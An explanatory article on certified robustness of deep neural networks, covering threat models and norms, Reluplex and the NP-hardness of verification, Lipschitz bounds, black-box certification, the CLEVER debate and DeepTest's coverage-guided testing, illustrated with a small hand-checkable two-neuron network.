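# Certified robustness of deep neural networks: what a certificate proves and how DeepTest, Reluplex and other methods compare

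## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to one particular input, within stated limits, will change a particular neural network's answer. Deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most image recognition, need such proofs because a change too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If someone changes an input within the stated limits and the network then gives a wrong answer, the changed input is called an adversarial example.

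Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and stronger attacks have broken many of them. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang call this an arms race in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, and say one hope of ending it is to build defences that provably hold against every attacker in some family. In *SoK Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xie and Li state the aim as "Prove adversarial example doesn't exist". Neither statement means much until someone specifies which changes to the input an attacker may make.

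Some writers describe certified robustness as attesting that a network resists spoofing. In computer security, spoofing means falsifying data to pass oneself off as someone else. For a classifier, it means presenting an input that the network misclassifies, such as a stop sign with a few altered pixels that it labels as a speed limit sign. To attest is to vouch for something in a form others can rely on, which here is a proof rather than an authority's approval. An aviation regulator certifying avionics also examines hardware, procedures and test records, so a robustness proof could be at most one part of the evidence.

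*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) presents a test generator that adds effects such as rain, fog, blur and camera rotation to road images and looks for driving errors. It can find errors but cannot prove that there are none. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an exact solver that, given enough time, either proves a stated property of a network or produces an input that violates it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is still based on that algorithm. The "SoK" by Li, Xie and Li (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey article in computer security) surveys certification methods and provides a toolbox and a benchmark for more than twenty of them. It is not itself a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a network.

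### Scores and margins

A trained network is a long but fixed formula. Its input is a list of numbers, which for an image are the brightness values of the pixels in each colour. Every layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple function. In the networks discussed here that function is usually ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero. If x_k is the list of numbers at layer k, then

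x_(k+1) = ReLU(W_k x_k + b_k),

where W_k is the table of weights and b_k the list of constants. The last layer leaves out the ReLU and yields one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights. Afterwards they stay put, which is what makes a proof possible at all.

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers (the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds) and scores five possible instructions to the aircraft. The instruction with the lowest score wins, though this sign convention is arbitrary.

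The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes, so that anyone can check it by hand. It will serve as the running example:

score A = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.1

score B = ReLU(x1 − x2)

For the input (0, 1), score A is ReLU(1) + 0.1 = 1.1 and score B is ReLU(−1) = 0, so the network classifies the input as A. The margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score, is 1.1. At the point (0.1, −0.1), score A falls to ReLU(0) + 0.1 = 0.1 and score B rises to ReLU(0.2) = 0.2, so the margin is −0.1 and the network classifies the point as B. A classification is safe as long as every margin is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, which a conservative verifier treats as unsafe.

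### Which changes count

Whether (0.1, −0.1) is an adversarial example for (0, 1) depends on how far the attacker may move the input. A threat model describes what the attacker may do. The most common one in the literature allows any change up to a distance epsilon (ε) from the original input, and the set of all inputs within that distance is called the perturbation region. Distance can be measured in several ways, called norms, and most certificates use one of three.

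The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, ignoring signs. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring signs. To get from (0, 1) to (0.1, −0.1), the attacker raises the first number by 0.1 and lowers the second by 1.1. The distance is 1.1 in l-infinity, about 1.105 in l2 and 1.2 in l1. In the plane, the points within a fixed distance of a given point form a square under l-infinity, a disc under l2 and a diamond under l1.

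For the same ε, the l1 diamond fits inside the l2 disc and the disc fits inside the l-infinity square, so an l-infinity certificate covers the other two norms at the same radius. An l2 certificate needs a much larger radius to cover an l-infinity region of radius ε: ε times the square root of the number of inputs. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. A common l-infinity limit for them is 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An l2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover that. A certified radius therefore has meaning only when its norm is given, and radii in different norms cannot be compared directly.

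ε also cannot grow without limit. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.5 can change every pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into the same uniform mid-grey. Two images with different labels can then become identical, and no classifier can label both correctly after the attack. Researchers often use a limit of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which is already 60% of that.

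The threat model limits only how the attacker may change the input. If the certificate is valid, the region contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker cannot find one there even with full knowledge of the weights, unlimited computing power and a method not yet invented. This is the certificate's advantage over a defence that has only withstood the attacks known when it was tested.

The region a certificate covers need not be a ball around a point. Katz and colleagues also proved statements about whole ranges of flight conditions, for example that the aircraft never receives the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. As with a ball, the claim holds for every input in the region.

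### Certification as a minimisation problem

Let x be the input, y its correct class and s_j the score of class j. For each rival class j, consider

m_j(ε) = the minimum of s_y(x′) − s_j(x′) over all x′ within distance ε of x.

This is the smallest margin over class j that an attacker can produce. If m_j(ε) is positive for every other class j, no allowed change can alter the prediction, and this guarantee is the certificate. With ten classes, each input requires nine such minimisations, while the example network requires only one.

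A verifier seldom needs to compute the exact minimum margin, because a proven positive lower bound is enough. In the example network with an l-infinity limit of 0.5 around (0, 1), x1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The sum x1 + x2 cannot fall below 0, so score A is at least 0.1. The difference x1 − x2 cannot rise above 0, so score B is exactly 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 throughout the square, which certifies the infinitely many inputs in it.

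With a limit of 0.6, the same argument fails. The sum can now fall to −0.2 and the difference can rise to 0.2, so the bounds allow a score A as low as 0.1 with a score B as high as 0.2, a margin of −0.1. No actual input produces that pair, because the sum is lowest at (−0.6, 0.4) and the difference is highest at (0.6, 0.4), which are different inputs. The negative margin appears because the argument bounds the two scores separately, although both depend on the same x1 and x2.

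A slightly more careful argument compares the two ReLU terms directly. Whenever x2 is zero or more, x1 + x2 is at least as large as x1 − x2, so ReLU(x1 + x2) is at least as large as ReLU(x1 − x2). With the extra 0.1, the margin is then at least 0.1. Within distance 1 of the input (0, 1), x2 is never negative, so the network is safe at radius 1, twice the radius the first argument established.

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance within which a given method has proved the input safe. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a better proof can increase it without any change to the network. Li and colleagues accordingly define certification as finding as large a safe radius as possible for a given network and input, and they treat a larger radius as a tighter certification. A small certified radius can mean that the network is fragile, or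 that it is robust but the proof is weak, and the radius alone is not enough to tell which.

### What an attack can establish

An attack gives an upper bound on the same minimum, because it evaluates the margin at particular points. If L is a verifier's lower bound on the smallest margin and U is the smallest margin an attack has found, the true minimum lies between L and U. If L is positive, the input is safe. If U is zero or negative, the input is unsafe, and the point where the attack found U is a counterexample. If L is zero or negative but U is positive, the bounds don't settle whether the input is safe.

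The distance to the nearest adversarial example, or safe radius, can also be bounded from both sides. In the example network, the point (0.1, −0.1) shows that the safe radius is below 1.1, and the argument about x2 shows that it is at least 1. Closing this gap completely requires an exact method.

A failed attack adds nothing to the lower bound, because it can miss an adversarial example within the perturbation region. The standard attack on image classifiers, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction in which the margin falls fastest and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. Suppose it starts at (0, 1) in the example network, with an allowance of 1.1. Score B is flat there and score A falls when both inputs fall, so the attack moves the input down and to the left. Just past (−0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs output zero and the margin stays at 0.1 in every direction,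 so the search stops. It finds no adversarial example, although the one at (0.1, −0.1) lies within its allowance.

Random guessing does a little better here. About one in ninety points in the allowed square gets the answer B, so a hundred random guesses miss all of them roughly one time in three. With only two inputs, a few hundred more guesses will almost certainly find one, but random guessing is not reliable with 3,072 inputs.

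Katz and colleagues saw the same problem in the aircraft networks. Earlier work on certifying the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they considered this insufficient to prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults.

### One input or a whole test set

Published results usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved safe at a stated radius. They rarely give the certified radius of a single image. Like that radius, certified accuracy is a lower bound. It bounds robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network would still classify correctly under the worst change allowed.

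Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. At a fixed ε, an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, and a verifier proves 45 of them safe. Robust accuracy on these images then lies between 45% and 60%. The status of the remaining 15 correctly classified images is unknown, because the attack failed on them but the verifier did not prove them safe. A better verifier might prove some of them safe, and a better attack might find adversarial examples for some.

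Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least ε. It equals ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows. If certified accuracy is 45% on 100 images, no attack in the region can make the network misclassify 45 particular images, and the other 55 have no guarantee. The 45% figure does not mean that each image is safe with a probability of 45%, or that the network withstands 45% of attacks. A large certified radius on one image also doesn't show what share of images reach that radius.

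The two bounds can be compared only if they refer to the same network. For CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, Li and colleagues list a best certified accuracy of 40.39% and a best accuracy against existing attacks of 71.29%, but these figures come from two different defences, so they do not bracket the robust accuracy of any one system. They show how far the two lines of research had got by early 2023.

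The proofs cover only the test images, so the share of images certified is also only an estimate for images in general. It has a margin of error even if every proof is correct. If a verifier certifies 40% of 500 randomly drawn images, the share among all images of that kind is probably between 36% and 44%.

### Sound, complete, and certain to a stated degree

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns "verified" or "not verified". It is sound if it never returns "verified" when an adversarial example exists within that radius of the input. A certificate guarantees robustness only if the verifier is sound. But soundness alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "not verified" is sound.

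Useful verifiers differ in how many safe inputs they can prove safe. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, so that "not verified" means an adversarial example exists. The first argument about the example network, which bounded each score separately, is sound but incomplete. At radius 0.6 it failed to certify a safe input. When an incomplete verifier returns "not verified", the user cannot tell whether the network is vulnerable or the bound was too loose.

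Katz and colleagues use "soundness" and "completeness" as logicians do when describing solvers. Their solver looks for an input that violates the desired property. It returns "satisfiable" with a violating input, or "unsatisfiable" if no such input exists and the property therefore holds. Soundness means that both results are correct, and completeness means that some sequence of the solver's steps always leads to one of them. They prove both properties for the algorithm in theory. In practice, the solver may need more time than it is given. A run that hits its time limit leaves the question undecided, and benchmarks count such inputs as not certified. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network.

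The guarantees above come from deterministic verification and are unconditional. Probabilistic verification guarantees only that, if an adversarial example exists, the verifier returns "not verified" with probability at least 1 − α, where the user picks α in advance. Researchers commonly set α to 0.001, for 99.9% confidence.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance, at most, that the verifier's own random draws lead it to certify an unsafe input. It is not an attacker's success rate, so an attacker who tries a thousand times cannot expect one success. If such a verifier were run on 10,000 unsafe inputs, it would wrongly certify at most ten on average. A correctly issued certificate guarantees as much within its region as any other certificate. Randomised smoothing, the main method of this kind, classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and its certificates apply to that voting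 procedure, not to the underlying network alone.

### What lies outside the certificate

A certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same near an input, but that answer may be wrong. If the true class of the input (0, 1) were B, the argument about x2 would still hold, and it would show that the example network is wrong at every point within distance 1. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly, which requires knowing the right label. A new image in the field has no such label, so a verifier can prove that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

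Each input needs its own proof. The example network also answers A at (1, 0), with scores of 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B. Lowering the second number by 0.1 gives (1, −0.1), where A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.1. So (1, 0) has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1, although (0, 1) is safe out to a distance of at least 1 and (1, 0) lies on the edge of the certified square around it. The certificate for (0, 1) covers only changes to (0, 1), and an attacker who starts from a genuine input at (1, 0) can change that input by the full allowed distance, which reaches points outside the square.

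The proof also applies only to a particular set of weights. Retraining the network, or rounding its weights so that it runs on a smaller chip, produces a different function, and the old certificates do not automatically apply to it.

An l-infinity certificate does not cover many ordinary changes to an image. Brightening, the simplest change that Tian and colleagues apply to road scenes, adds the same constant to every pixel. Under a limit of 8/255, brightening by 8 steps falls inside the certified region and brightening by 20 steps falls outside it, though a driver would hardly care about either. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel is harmless to a human eye, but where a dark edge meets a bright sky, it may change a pixel's value by most of its range, far beyond any limit in common use. Rotation has the same effect, and rain and fog can also exceed the limit. A network can therefore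 be certified on every image in a test set and still steer wrongly in drizzle. Li and colleagues expect the techniques to carry over to other threat models, including transformed images, stickers that cover part of a scene, and substituted words in a text. Each needs its own description of the allowed changes and a new proof.

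## Why is it hard to certify a large network, or one seen only as a black box?

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative, and in either mode it is a linear operation. Finding the smallest margin in an l-infinity region is hard only because the modes are not known. If every mode were known, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula, and finding that margin would be a linear program, the task of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Computers solve linear programs quickly even with thousands of variables.

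For some neurons the mode is easy to establish. Li and colleagues call a neuron stable over a region if a verifier can prove that its input keeps the same sign throughout, and unstable otherwise. In the example network, both neurons are stable within 0.5 of (0, 1). Within 0.6 both are unstable, and a verifier that wants the exact answer has four cases to go through:

| Sign of x1 + x2 | Sign of x1 − x2 | Margin | Smallest margin in the square |
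|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2·x2 + 0.1 | 0.9 |
| positive | negative | x1 + x2 + 0.1 | 0.1 |
| negative | negative | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| negative | positive | | no such point |

The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, whereas bounding each score separately guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.1. Splitting into cases removes the error introduced by the separate bounds, but each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. One of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, and if all of them were unstable there could be up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Checking them all at a billion cases a second would take more than 10^73 years.

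Katz and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers that enumerate the cases run into this explosion in practice as well as in theory. Dedicated tools before Reluplex had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Logic puzzles inside a network

Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm can avoid the enumeration for every network. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Many scheduling and routing problems are NP-complete, and in half a century nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

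To prove a new problem NP-hard, one usually takes a known NP-hard problem and disguises it as the new one. Katz and colleagues start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three terms with "or". For example:

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r)

The disguise is a network that takes p, q and r as inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not q" becomes 1 − q. A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

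1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three terms are 0, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. If one term is 1, it gives 1 − 0 = 1. If two or three terms are 1, the number inside the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is still 1, whereas a plain sum would give 2 or 3. "And" is encoded by adding the clause outputs and requiring the total to equal the number of clauses.

In the example, the two clause outputs are

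y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

y2 = 1 − ReLU(p + q − r − 1)

and the formula holds when y1 + y2 = 2. Setting p to 1 and the others to 0 gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 1, so this choice satisfies the formula. Setting p and q to 1 and r to 0 gives y1 = 1 but y2 = 0, and indeed the second clause fails there. A program that can tell whether any input brings the sum to 2 can tell whether the formula has a solution.

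The argument so far has a gap, because the network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1. For example, three variables p, q and r can form eight three-term clauses, depending on which variables are negated. The formula containing all eight has no solution, because each of the eight possible assignments of 0s and 1s violates one clause. But if p = q = r = 0.5, every term is 0.5, so the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause outputs 1, and the total is the required 8, which wrongly indicates that the formula has a solution.

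Katz and colleagues try to rule out fractions by adding a small piece of network to each input x, which computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a tiny ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the radius of a perturbation region.) They claim that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this is wrong. At x = 2ε both terms are zero, which is within the permitted range, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement is

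ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which must equal zero. The two ReLUs together give the distance of x from ½, so the expression is zero only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. At 0.5 it is −½, and the false solution disappears. The theorem survives with this repair. (A later version of the Reluplex paper repairs the same flaw in a different way.)

The construction may look remote from image classification, since it asks whether an output can hit an exact value. Sälzer and Lange also compress it into a single hidden layer, and that version turns directly into a robustness question. Write |t| for ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and let a two-class network have the scores

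score A = 1.5

score B = |p − ½| + |q − ½| + |r − ½| − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) − ReLU(p + q − r − 1).

At (½, ½, ½) score B is 0, so the network answers A with a margin of 1.5. Within an l-infinity distance of ½, each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the first three terms of score B add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1. The remaining two terms subtract 1 for each violated clause. Score B therefore equals score A exactly at the formula's solutions. At (1, 0, 0) the scores tie, which counts as unsafe, and at (1, 1, 0) the margin is still 1. Deciding whether this network is robust at (½, ½, ½) therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution. The same construction works for a formula with thousands of clauses, using two ReLUs per variable and one per clause.

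So one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. Sälzer and Lange show that the general problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant is restricted to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

The proof of the theorem's other half, membership in NP, also needed a repair. Katz and colleagues argue that a violating input is sufficient evidence, because anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But they don't show that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the modes of the ReLUs as evidence. Given the right list of modes, finding a violating input is a linear program, and any linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of manageable length. Both kinds of evidence show only that a network is unsafe. No one knows of a proof format that stays short for every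 safe network, and a certificate of safety may have to deal with all the cases somehow.

### What the theorem leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks to verify that someone could construct, and the ones in the proof encode logic puzzles. A network trained to steer an aircraft or read a digit may not be among them. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many ReLUs during a search, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more, and they proved properties of the aircraft networks. According to Li and colleagues, all complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, but some have handled networks of several thousand neurons.

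The difficulty of a given question depends mostly on how many neurons are unstable. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Stable neurons do not count towards this limit because they act as linear operations. The same network can therefore be easy to certify at a small radius but infeasible to certify at a larger one, where more of its neurons are unstable. Training can also make certification easier by producing networks with fewer unstable neurons.

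The difficulty of certifying a network is not evidence that the network is fragile. The network built from the eight contradictory clauses is safe throughout its region, though proving this may take a long time.

The theorem applies to verifiers that must settle every case. A sound verifier can be fast if it may sometimes return "not verified" for a safe input. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, any fast, sound verifier must sometimes do so.

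### Speed against tightness

Nearly all practical methods trade exactness against speed, which Li and colleagues describe as a trade-off between tightness and scalability. They compare families of methods by the largest standard data set whose networks each can handle in practical time, for instance within four hours. In their comparison, complete methods and the tightest incomplete ones can handle networks only up to the size used for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Looser methods can handle those used for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. Only methods for smoothed networks can handle networks of the size used for the full ImageNet collection, and those methods gave no useful guarantee in the l-infinity norm.

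The loosest families keep the least information as they move through the network. Interval arithmetic, which the first argument in the example used to bound the two scores, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron and discards information about how the neurons depend on each other. The resulting error is modest with one layer but compounds with depth. Suppose every layer turns two numbers u and v into u + v and u − v, plus a constant large enough to keep all values positive, so that every ReLU is stable and passes its input on. If u and v can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, then both outputs of the first layer can vary by 0.2, and interval arithmetic gets this right. The second layer adds and subtracts those outputs, and apart from constants the results are 2u and 2v, which vary by 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives 0.4 because it treats the layer's two inputs as independent.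 The ratio of the computed variation to the true one doubles every two layers. After 20 layers the true variation is about 102 and the computed one about 105,000, too large by a factor of 1,024.

A method that tracks how u and v are related would handle this network exactly, because the network is linear. An unstable ReLU is not linear, so any fast method has to replace it with a simpler approximation, which introduces an error that later layers multiply and pass on. Wider bounds at one layer also make it harder to prove that neurons in the next are stable, and each neuron not proven stable adds its own error. By the last layer, the bound may be too loose to certify anything, even at a radius where no adversarial example exists.

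### Two kinds of black box

People often call a neural network a black box because nobody can say what its weights mean. The term can also mean that the weights are unavailable, and only this is a problem for a verifier, which needs their numerical values for its calculations. The table above would be the same whether or not x1 + x2 stood for anything. Katz and colleagues write that the structure of large networks makes them incomprehensible to humans, but they take this as a reason to automate the proofs.

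"Black box" can also mean that the weights are not available at all. A company may rent out a classifier over the internet, or a supplier may deliver it in a sealed device, so that the user can only choose inputs and see the answers. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats this query-only access and full knowledge of the network as the two ends of a scale. An attacker who makes more queries knows more about the classifier, but knows it exactly only in the limit of infinitely many. A tester who wants to certify a network from queries alone can make only finitely many, so the tester's knowledge of it is also incomplete.

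The example network shows what can go wrong. Suppose a tester has queried any finite number of points within distance 1 of (0, 1), and all of them got the answer A. Now add to score B ten times the quantity

ReLU(1 − (|x1 − a| + |x2 − b|)/δ).

This is a spike that rises to 1 at (a, b) and is zero farther than δ from it. It takes only five more ReLUs. The tester's points leave gaps, which more queries would shrink but not eliminate, so some choice of a, b and δ puts the spike inside one. The altered network then gives the same scores as the original at every point the tester tried, but classifies (a, b) as B. A tester who certifies the original based on those queries would have to certify the altered network too, and that certificate would be false.

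The argument relies on the tester knowing nothing about the function. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies a third party certifying a classifier with a limited number of queries, and identifies kinds of classifier and perturbation for which a finite number is enough. A simple case is a two-class linear classifier, which divides the input space with a flat boundary. If all corners of a flat-sided region get the same answer, so does every point between them. An l1 region around a 784-pixel image, the size of an MNIST digit, has 1,568 corners, so 1,568 queries would certify it. But the tester has to know beforehand that the classifier is linear, because queries cannot establish that.

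### A limit on how fast the output can change

For a deep network, the most useful thing to know in advance is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the margin never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. If the margin at an input is m, it stays positive at every distance below m/L. In the example network, changing both inputs by up to d changes the margin by at most 2d, so L is 2 in the l-infinity norm. The margin at (0, 1) is 1.1, so a single query certifies every radius below 0.55. Interval arithmetic has the same limit, which is well below the limit of 1 that the careful argument gave.

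Each query certifies a small square around the queried point, so more queries can certify a larger region. The margin is at least 0.1 everywhere within distance 1 of (0, 1), so the tester can divide that region into 21 by 21 equal squares, query the centre of each, and certify the whole region with 441 queries. For an image with 784 pixels, the same grid would take 21^784 queries, or about 10^1037.

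Arranging the query points better does not make the plan practical. An l-infinity region in 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236, and a cube narrower than the region can contain at most one of them. So unless some query rules out adversarial examples throughout a cube as wide as the region, the tester needs at least one query per corner. Any corner left out could be an adversarial example without violating the Lipschitz limit.

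The tester also needs a value for L. Queries cannot supply it, because the spike in the altered network makes the true constant much larger without changing any answer the tester has seen. With access to the weights, a program can compute a valid upper bound layer by layer, but Li and colleagues rank general Lipschitz bounds as the loosest family, useful mainly for networks whose training kept the constant small. Like the exact margin, the exact constant is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proves that computing it is NP-hard even for a network with two layers. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than the usual one, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonably close approximation. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment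 and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that for networks with three layers, approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard.

### What random tests can establish

Random queries can bound, with some confidence, the fraction of the perturbation region that the network gets wrong, though this is weaker than a certificate. Suppose that fraction is f. The chance that N independent random points all miss the failures is (1 − f)^N, which is at most e^(−fN), or about 5% when fN is 3. So if none of N tests fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failing fraction is below about 3/N, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. If all 1.5 million simulated encounters of the aircraft system had been independent and free of faults, the limit would be two in a million.

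The number of inputs does not appear in this formula, so the method works as well for photographs as for the two-input example. The result may be enough for faults that strike at random, such as sensor noise, but an attacker does not pick points at random. A single failing point has no volume, and in many dimensions even a wide failing region takes up hardly any of the perturbation region. A cube half as wide as the perturbation region in each of 784 directions fills one part in 10^236 of it. No feasible number of random tests would land there, but an attacker who knows the weights and follows the slope of the margin might well find it. Randomised smoothing can turn random samples into certificates because the noise it adds to the input limits how fast the outcome of its vote can change.

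### CLEVER, an estimate of a lower bound

When the exact Lipschitz constant is too hard to compute and the provable limits on it are too loose, CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates it from samples. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. The program draws random points within some distance R of the input and computes the gradient of the margin at each, which gives how steeply the margin changes there. The local Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the region. To estimate it, the program takes the steepest slope in each of many batches of points and fits a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate extremes from limited data. The upper end of the curve serves as L, and the CLEVER score is the smaller of m/L and R, where m is the margin at the input.

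The method works on much larger networks than exact verifiers could handle at the time. Weng and colleagues ran it on a 121-layer ImageNet network. Over 100 images, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 in the l2 norm, while a strong attack needed an average change of 0.206. The score is below the attack's average, as a lower bound must be, but this is a weak check because the attack may have missed the nearest adversarial example, which could be closer than the score.

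Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructs a case where the estimate fails badly. He takes a fragile network and rounds every input to one of 255 levels before it enters. This barely changes what the network does, but it makes the combined function flat almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, as if the margin never changed, and the CLEVER score rises to its maximum, R.

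Goodfellow replaces the staircase's jumps with steep ramps so that the function has a Lipschitz constant, since one could argue that CLEVER was never meant for functions without one. With a single input number and ramps a millionth of a step wide, 20,000 random points would miss every ramp about 98% of the time. This is an instance of gradient masking, where a network's gradients give no useful information about its weaknesses. Gradient masking can also happen by accident, when rounding in the computer turns a very small gradient into zero. CLEVER gives no warning in these cases, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

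Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can get around it. Since rounding hardly changes the image, the program can compute gradients as if the step left the image unchanged. They tested this on the ImageNet network with two such steps, coarser colours and JPEG compression. The scores did not rise, as one would hope with a defence that only hides the gradients. For the runner-up class, they fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with coarser colours and to 0.115 with JPEG compression.

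The reply answers the staircase example but not the general objection. Goodfellow had accepted that the estimates may be reasonable if the user knows what is masking the gradients and can remove it. He was worried about masking that nobody has noticed, and the reply offers no way to detect it. The samples would still miss a narrow spike like the one in the altered example network. The reply also makes clear that CLEVER computes gradients from the weights and is not intended for black boxes that can only be queried. In probabilistic verification, the user sets in advance how often an unsafe input may be missed, but CLEVER gives no limit on how often its score is too high.

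## What can DeepTest and other testing tools show?

Testers can look for failures in a network they cannot prove safe, and they can search beyond a small l-infinity region. DeepTest looks for failures under conditions that a car's camera might encounter. Tian and colleagues tried it on three networks that steer a car from camera images. These networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had come second, third and sixth in a competition run by Udacity, an online education company.

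DeepTest changes ordinary road images in nine ways. It can brighten them, raise the contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant, or shift, scale, shear (slant) or rotate them. It can also blur them by mixing each pixel with its neighbours, or add rain or fog with stacked Adobe Photoshop filters. Every change except rain and fog comes in several strengths. For instance, brightness goes up by 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and rotation runs from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3. Some settings are drastic, such as enlarging a road scene six times, which leaves little of the road in view.

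Combining the changes produces far too many images to run through a network, so DeepTest needs a rule for choosing among them. It also needs a way to recognise a wrong answer, because no human driver steered through the altered scene.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This measure is useless for a neural network, where almost any input runs all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line in each network they examined. They proposed a substitute:

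neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test input activates) / (all neurons in the network)

A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. DeepTest rescales the outputs within each layer and uses a threshold of 0.2. For ReLU networks, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a simpler definition, in which a neuron is covered if its value is positive.

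The example network's two neurons are ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). The input (0, 1) gives outputs of 1 and 0, so it covers one of the two neurons, or 50%. The input (1, 0) gives 1 and 1, so the two inputs together reach 100%. The network answers A for both. If that is correct, this test set has full coverage and no failures, yet it misses the adversarial example at (1, −0.1). *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also reports that, in practice, faulty behaviour still turned up after tests had reached 100% neuron coverage.

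DeepTest uses coverage to steer a greedy search, meaning one that takes any immediate gain without looking ahead. The search works as follows:

1. Take an image from a stack that at first holds only unaltered road images.
2. Apply two changes to it, with strengths chosen at random, and run the network on the result.
3. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image activated, keep it as a test, add it to the stack, and give those two types of change priority in later attempts.
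4. Otherwise discard it, and after a set number of failed attempts go on to the next image in the stack.

The guided search is good at raising coverage. For the part of Chauffeur that processes single images, 100 unaltered road images covered 46% of the neurons. Applying seven changes at ten strengths to each image produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 new images. For Epoch, the corresponding figures were 25%, 41% and 51%, and the guided search used 221 new images.

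Higher coverage does not necessarily mean more failures found. In the example network, (1, −0.1) activates the same two neurons as (1, 0), so a search that has already tried (1, 0) would discard (1, −0.1), even though the network gets it wrong.

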